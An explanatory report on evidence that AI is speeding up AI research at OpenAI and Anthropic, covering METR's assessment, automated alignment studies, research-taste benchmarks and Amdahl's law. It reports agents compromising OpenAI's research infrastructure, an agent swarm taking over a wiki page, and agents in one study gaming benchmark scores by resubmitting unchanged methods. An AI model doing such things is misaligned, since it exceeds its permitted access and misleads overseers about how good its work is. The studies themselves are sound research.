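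Heavy use does not show how much the research gained. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the 3.1 days as one that spends all night fixing an important bug. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

The agents' success rate is more informative, and it generally rose between January and July on both short and long tasks. However, an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many of the hardest to check. Humans also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

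OpenAI therefore has a reasonable case that it met its target, since its definition of an intern allows for human direction, but the evidence comes from the company. Fortune (2026) attributed the claim to OpenAI's "own metrics". It also mentioned evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it, which is a reason to want outside checks.

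The 2028 target is much more demanding. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. A true automated researcher would presumably have to do some of this work, and success at well-defined tasks is only indirect evidence that an AI could do it.

Safety measures can also slow AI research. On 20 July, after learning that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train models, then restored it under much tighter restrictions. The computing power going into reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. A model that writes a geometry proof does not need such deep access to a company's systems, so the unit distance result gave no indication of this slowdown.

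### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate comes from its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The rise is so steep that moderate errors would not remove it, as long as they were similar in both months. The 26% is less certain, because Claude might rate its own work too generously. It also depends on what counts as leading. If an engineer chooses a goal and an agent does everything else under supervision, raters might disagree about which of them led the work. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, which sensibly puts "leads" in quotation marks.

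Even an accurate share would not show whether the research had become faster. To find out, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to study Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team looked at internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace.

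The METR team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance, though they thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year.

METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI has sped up AI research, because outsiders made it and had access to private data. But it is rough. The pace rose by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether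 METR chose the right one.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's finding was narrower, since much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Models can do well on such tasks and still fall short in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its general index of AI capability.

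### Fixing known failures and judging new ideas

Two studies from August 2026 compared AI with human researchers in AI safety, the effort to stop AI systems from causing harm. AI agents did better than the researchers in one study, where they could test their ideas against a score, but models did worse in the other, where they had to judge research proposals without testing them.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, inventing claims that a source does not support, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure and could build on one another's results. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and submitted its code to an AI monitor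 for approval. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, and proposed another method. This continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model's score rose from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, the method had achieved half of the possible improvement. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the shares achieved on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

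For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the small model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

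The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Part of the agents' lead is luck, because even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the best score would tend to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. And on three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero once the researchers had excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

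In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Human guidance may have added little because an agent that started with a poor idea could soon replace it. Fast tests that use few resources can partly make up for a lack of judgment about what to try.

Benchmarks are also easier to exploit than proof checkers. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score through random variation. This would not work with the proof checker Lean, because running it again cannot make a wrong proof correct. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that agents that pursue high scores more aggressively could manipulate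 the tests in worse ways.

A high score may not carry over to real systems either. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two people closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

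Chen and colleagues did have some success with a large model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to devise training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The AI therefore did useful work on a leading model, but only on failures that people had already identified and could measure.

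Chen and colleagues expect harder safety problems to slow the agents down. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each test would take far longer than half an hour. New or rare failures may have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could recognise a promising proposal before anyone had done the research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety projects and asked experienced researchers to rate them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their ratings. From these ratings, Baig and colleagues made 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the raters were strongly confident.

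The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would agree with the experts in 77% of the pairs. That figure is also uncertain, and a more common calculation gives 83%, though it covers only 50 of the pairs.

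In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. General progress in AI had not obviously improved this kind of judgment, even as models were proving famous theorems.

If the experts' ratings are right, a laboratory that chose one proposal from each of 100 such pairs would pick the better one about 60 times by following Fable 5 and 77 times by following a researcher. The 17 additional poorer choices matter if each project takes months, but if a project takes half an hour, the laboratory can try both proposals.

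*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested judgment on a much larger scale. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields, using only literature from 2025 or earlier, and compared the proposals with what people in those fields published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods but rarely the specific approaches that people later used.

Both tests measure agreement with people, who can be wrong. Before May, most specialists believed the unit distance conjecture, so they would probably have rated a proposal to disprove it using number fields of growing degree poorly. A model that had learned to agree with them might have rejected the idea that worked. TASTE and *IdeaTaste* could therefore score a model too low if it identifies good ideas a field has overlooked.

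In *IdeaTaste*, experts reviewed proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and they judged that the AI proposals lagged most in their likelihood of success. AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak rather than missed opportunities. The reviewers could still share their field's blind spots, and only carrying out the projects would show whether they were right. But one success with a neglected idea in geometry is not a good reason to trust a model's unusual ideas in general.

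Models may be improving at smaller decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise is a sign of progress, but the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had done badly. These decisions are also easier to learn from than a choice of research programme, because their results appear within the same session.

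### New proteins and a disputed enzyme

Biology is a more direct test of OpenAI's claim in May that the abilities behind the disproof would be useful in other sciences. On 24 November the company published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), which reports that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this. The proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do.

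In laboratory tests, proteins made from GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs succeeded, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a report in Nature.

In mathematics, a type of argument that is wrong 89% of the time would be a poor guide to the truth, but an 11% success rate can be very useful in protein design because laboratory tests show which designs work. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a team that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. In practice, some targets are harder than others, so the team might get several successes on one target and none on another.

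The result makes it more likely that the models' abilities extend beyond mathematics, which the unit distance proof could not show. It doesn't show that a general-purpose model can replace specialised ones, because specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and choose which candidates to test. The 11% success rate is also hard to judge without the rate for specialised models alone on the same five targets.

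Binding is fairly quick to test. A protein that binds well in a laboratory dish may still be harmful, break down in the body or do nothing for the patient, and finding that out takes much longer. Protein design is therefore one of the parts of biology most like mathematics, with a clear goal and a reliable test, and success there is weaker evidence about the rest of medicine.

Anthropic's main example from biology was a discovery whose value was harder to establish. In September the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial antiviral defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. If all the agents ran for the whole time, they worked about 20,000 hours, roughly as many as one person works in ten years.

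The search was fast, but in early October nobody knew what the enzyme system did. Biologists can use the databases to confirm that a DNA sequence exists and looks like a known one, but to learn its function they have to make the enzymes and experiment with them. Running more agents on the databases cannot replace those experiments. CRISPR became important because of what people could do with it.

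The discovery's novelty was also disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic had said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

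If Mestre is right about the guidance, the enzyme is weaker evidence than the unit distance proof that AI can make discoveries by itself. If he is right that the Copenhagen team already had the result, the enzyme is also weak evidence that AI is speeding up science, because the team could have published without Anthropic's agents and AI would have brought the result forward by only a short time. It was easier to judge whether anyone had already solved the unit distance problem, because mathematicians had recorded for decades that it was unsolved.

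### When only one step gets faster

A project speeds up much less than its fastest step. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

new time / old time = (1 − p) + p/s

If AI makes half of a project's work ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55% of its former time, so it finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for two different shares of the work.

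| Speed of the AI's part | AI does half of the work | AI does 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times as fast | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times as fast | 2.0 times | 9.2 times |
| Takes no time at all | 2 times | 10 times |

Once AI has made its half of the work ten times faster, the other half takes up 91% of the total time. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, and the team would gain more by speeding up the slow half. Similarly, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. It also says computing power may become a more important limit.

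Human review has already become one such limit at Anthropic because Claude was producing code so quickly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. By the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Yet METR's central estimate for August to October was that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

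The amount of code researchers produce is a poor but still useful measure of their research. Kwa (2026), in an analysis for METR, calculated that the 8-fold increase implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that a line of code was worth as much as before, and other people at METR disagreed with the conclusion. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about 4 times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

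Amdahl's law also applies to Anthropic's 26%. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For it to go twice as fast, AI would also have to speed up the work that people lead. That is plausible, since Anthropic's staff use Claude for much of their own work.

Anthropic argues that a lack of judgment would not hold AI research back for long. It says great new ideas are rare in the field, and most progress comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People might then spend their time setting directions, a small share of the work, while AI does the rest. If that share were 5% and AI did everything else instantly, research could go 20 times as fast.

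This argument is strongest where tests take little time and computing power, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. A team with fast experiments can try many ideas instead of debating which is best, so it needs less judgment, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same. The argument is weaker for the largest experiments, such as training a new leading model, because a company can run only a few of them and has to choose well. Reviewing the agents' work and waiting for computing power also take time, and neither is part of setting a direction. The gap between METR's estimate of 2 and the possible 20 suggests that such limits still mattered a great deal in the autumn.

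Software development outside the AI companies followed a similar pattern. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

These two numbers would fit Amdahl's law if coding made up about 36% of the work behind a release and the rest, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval, went no faster. Alternatively, programmers may have written more code for each release, or started more projects that they never finished. In any of these cases, measuring only the coding would greatly overestimate the increase in finished software. Downloads did not rise to match, so much of the additional software may have found few users.
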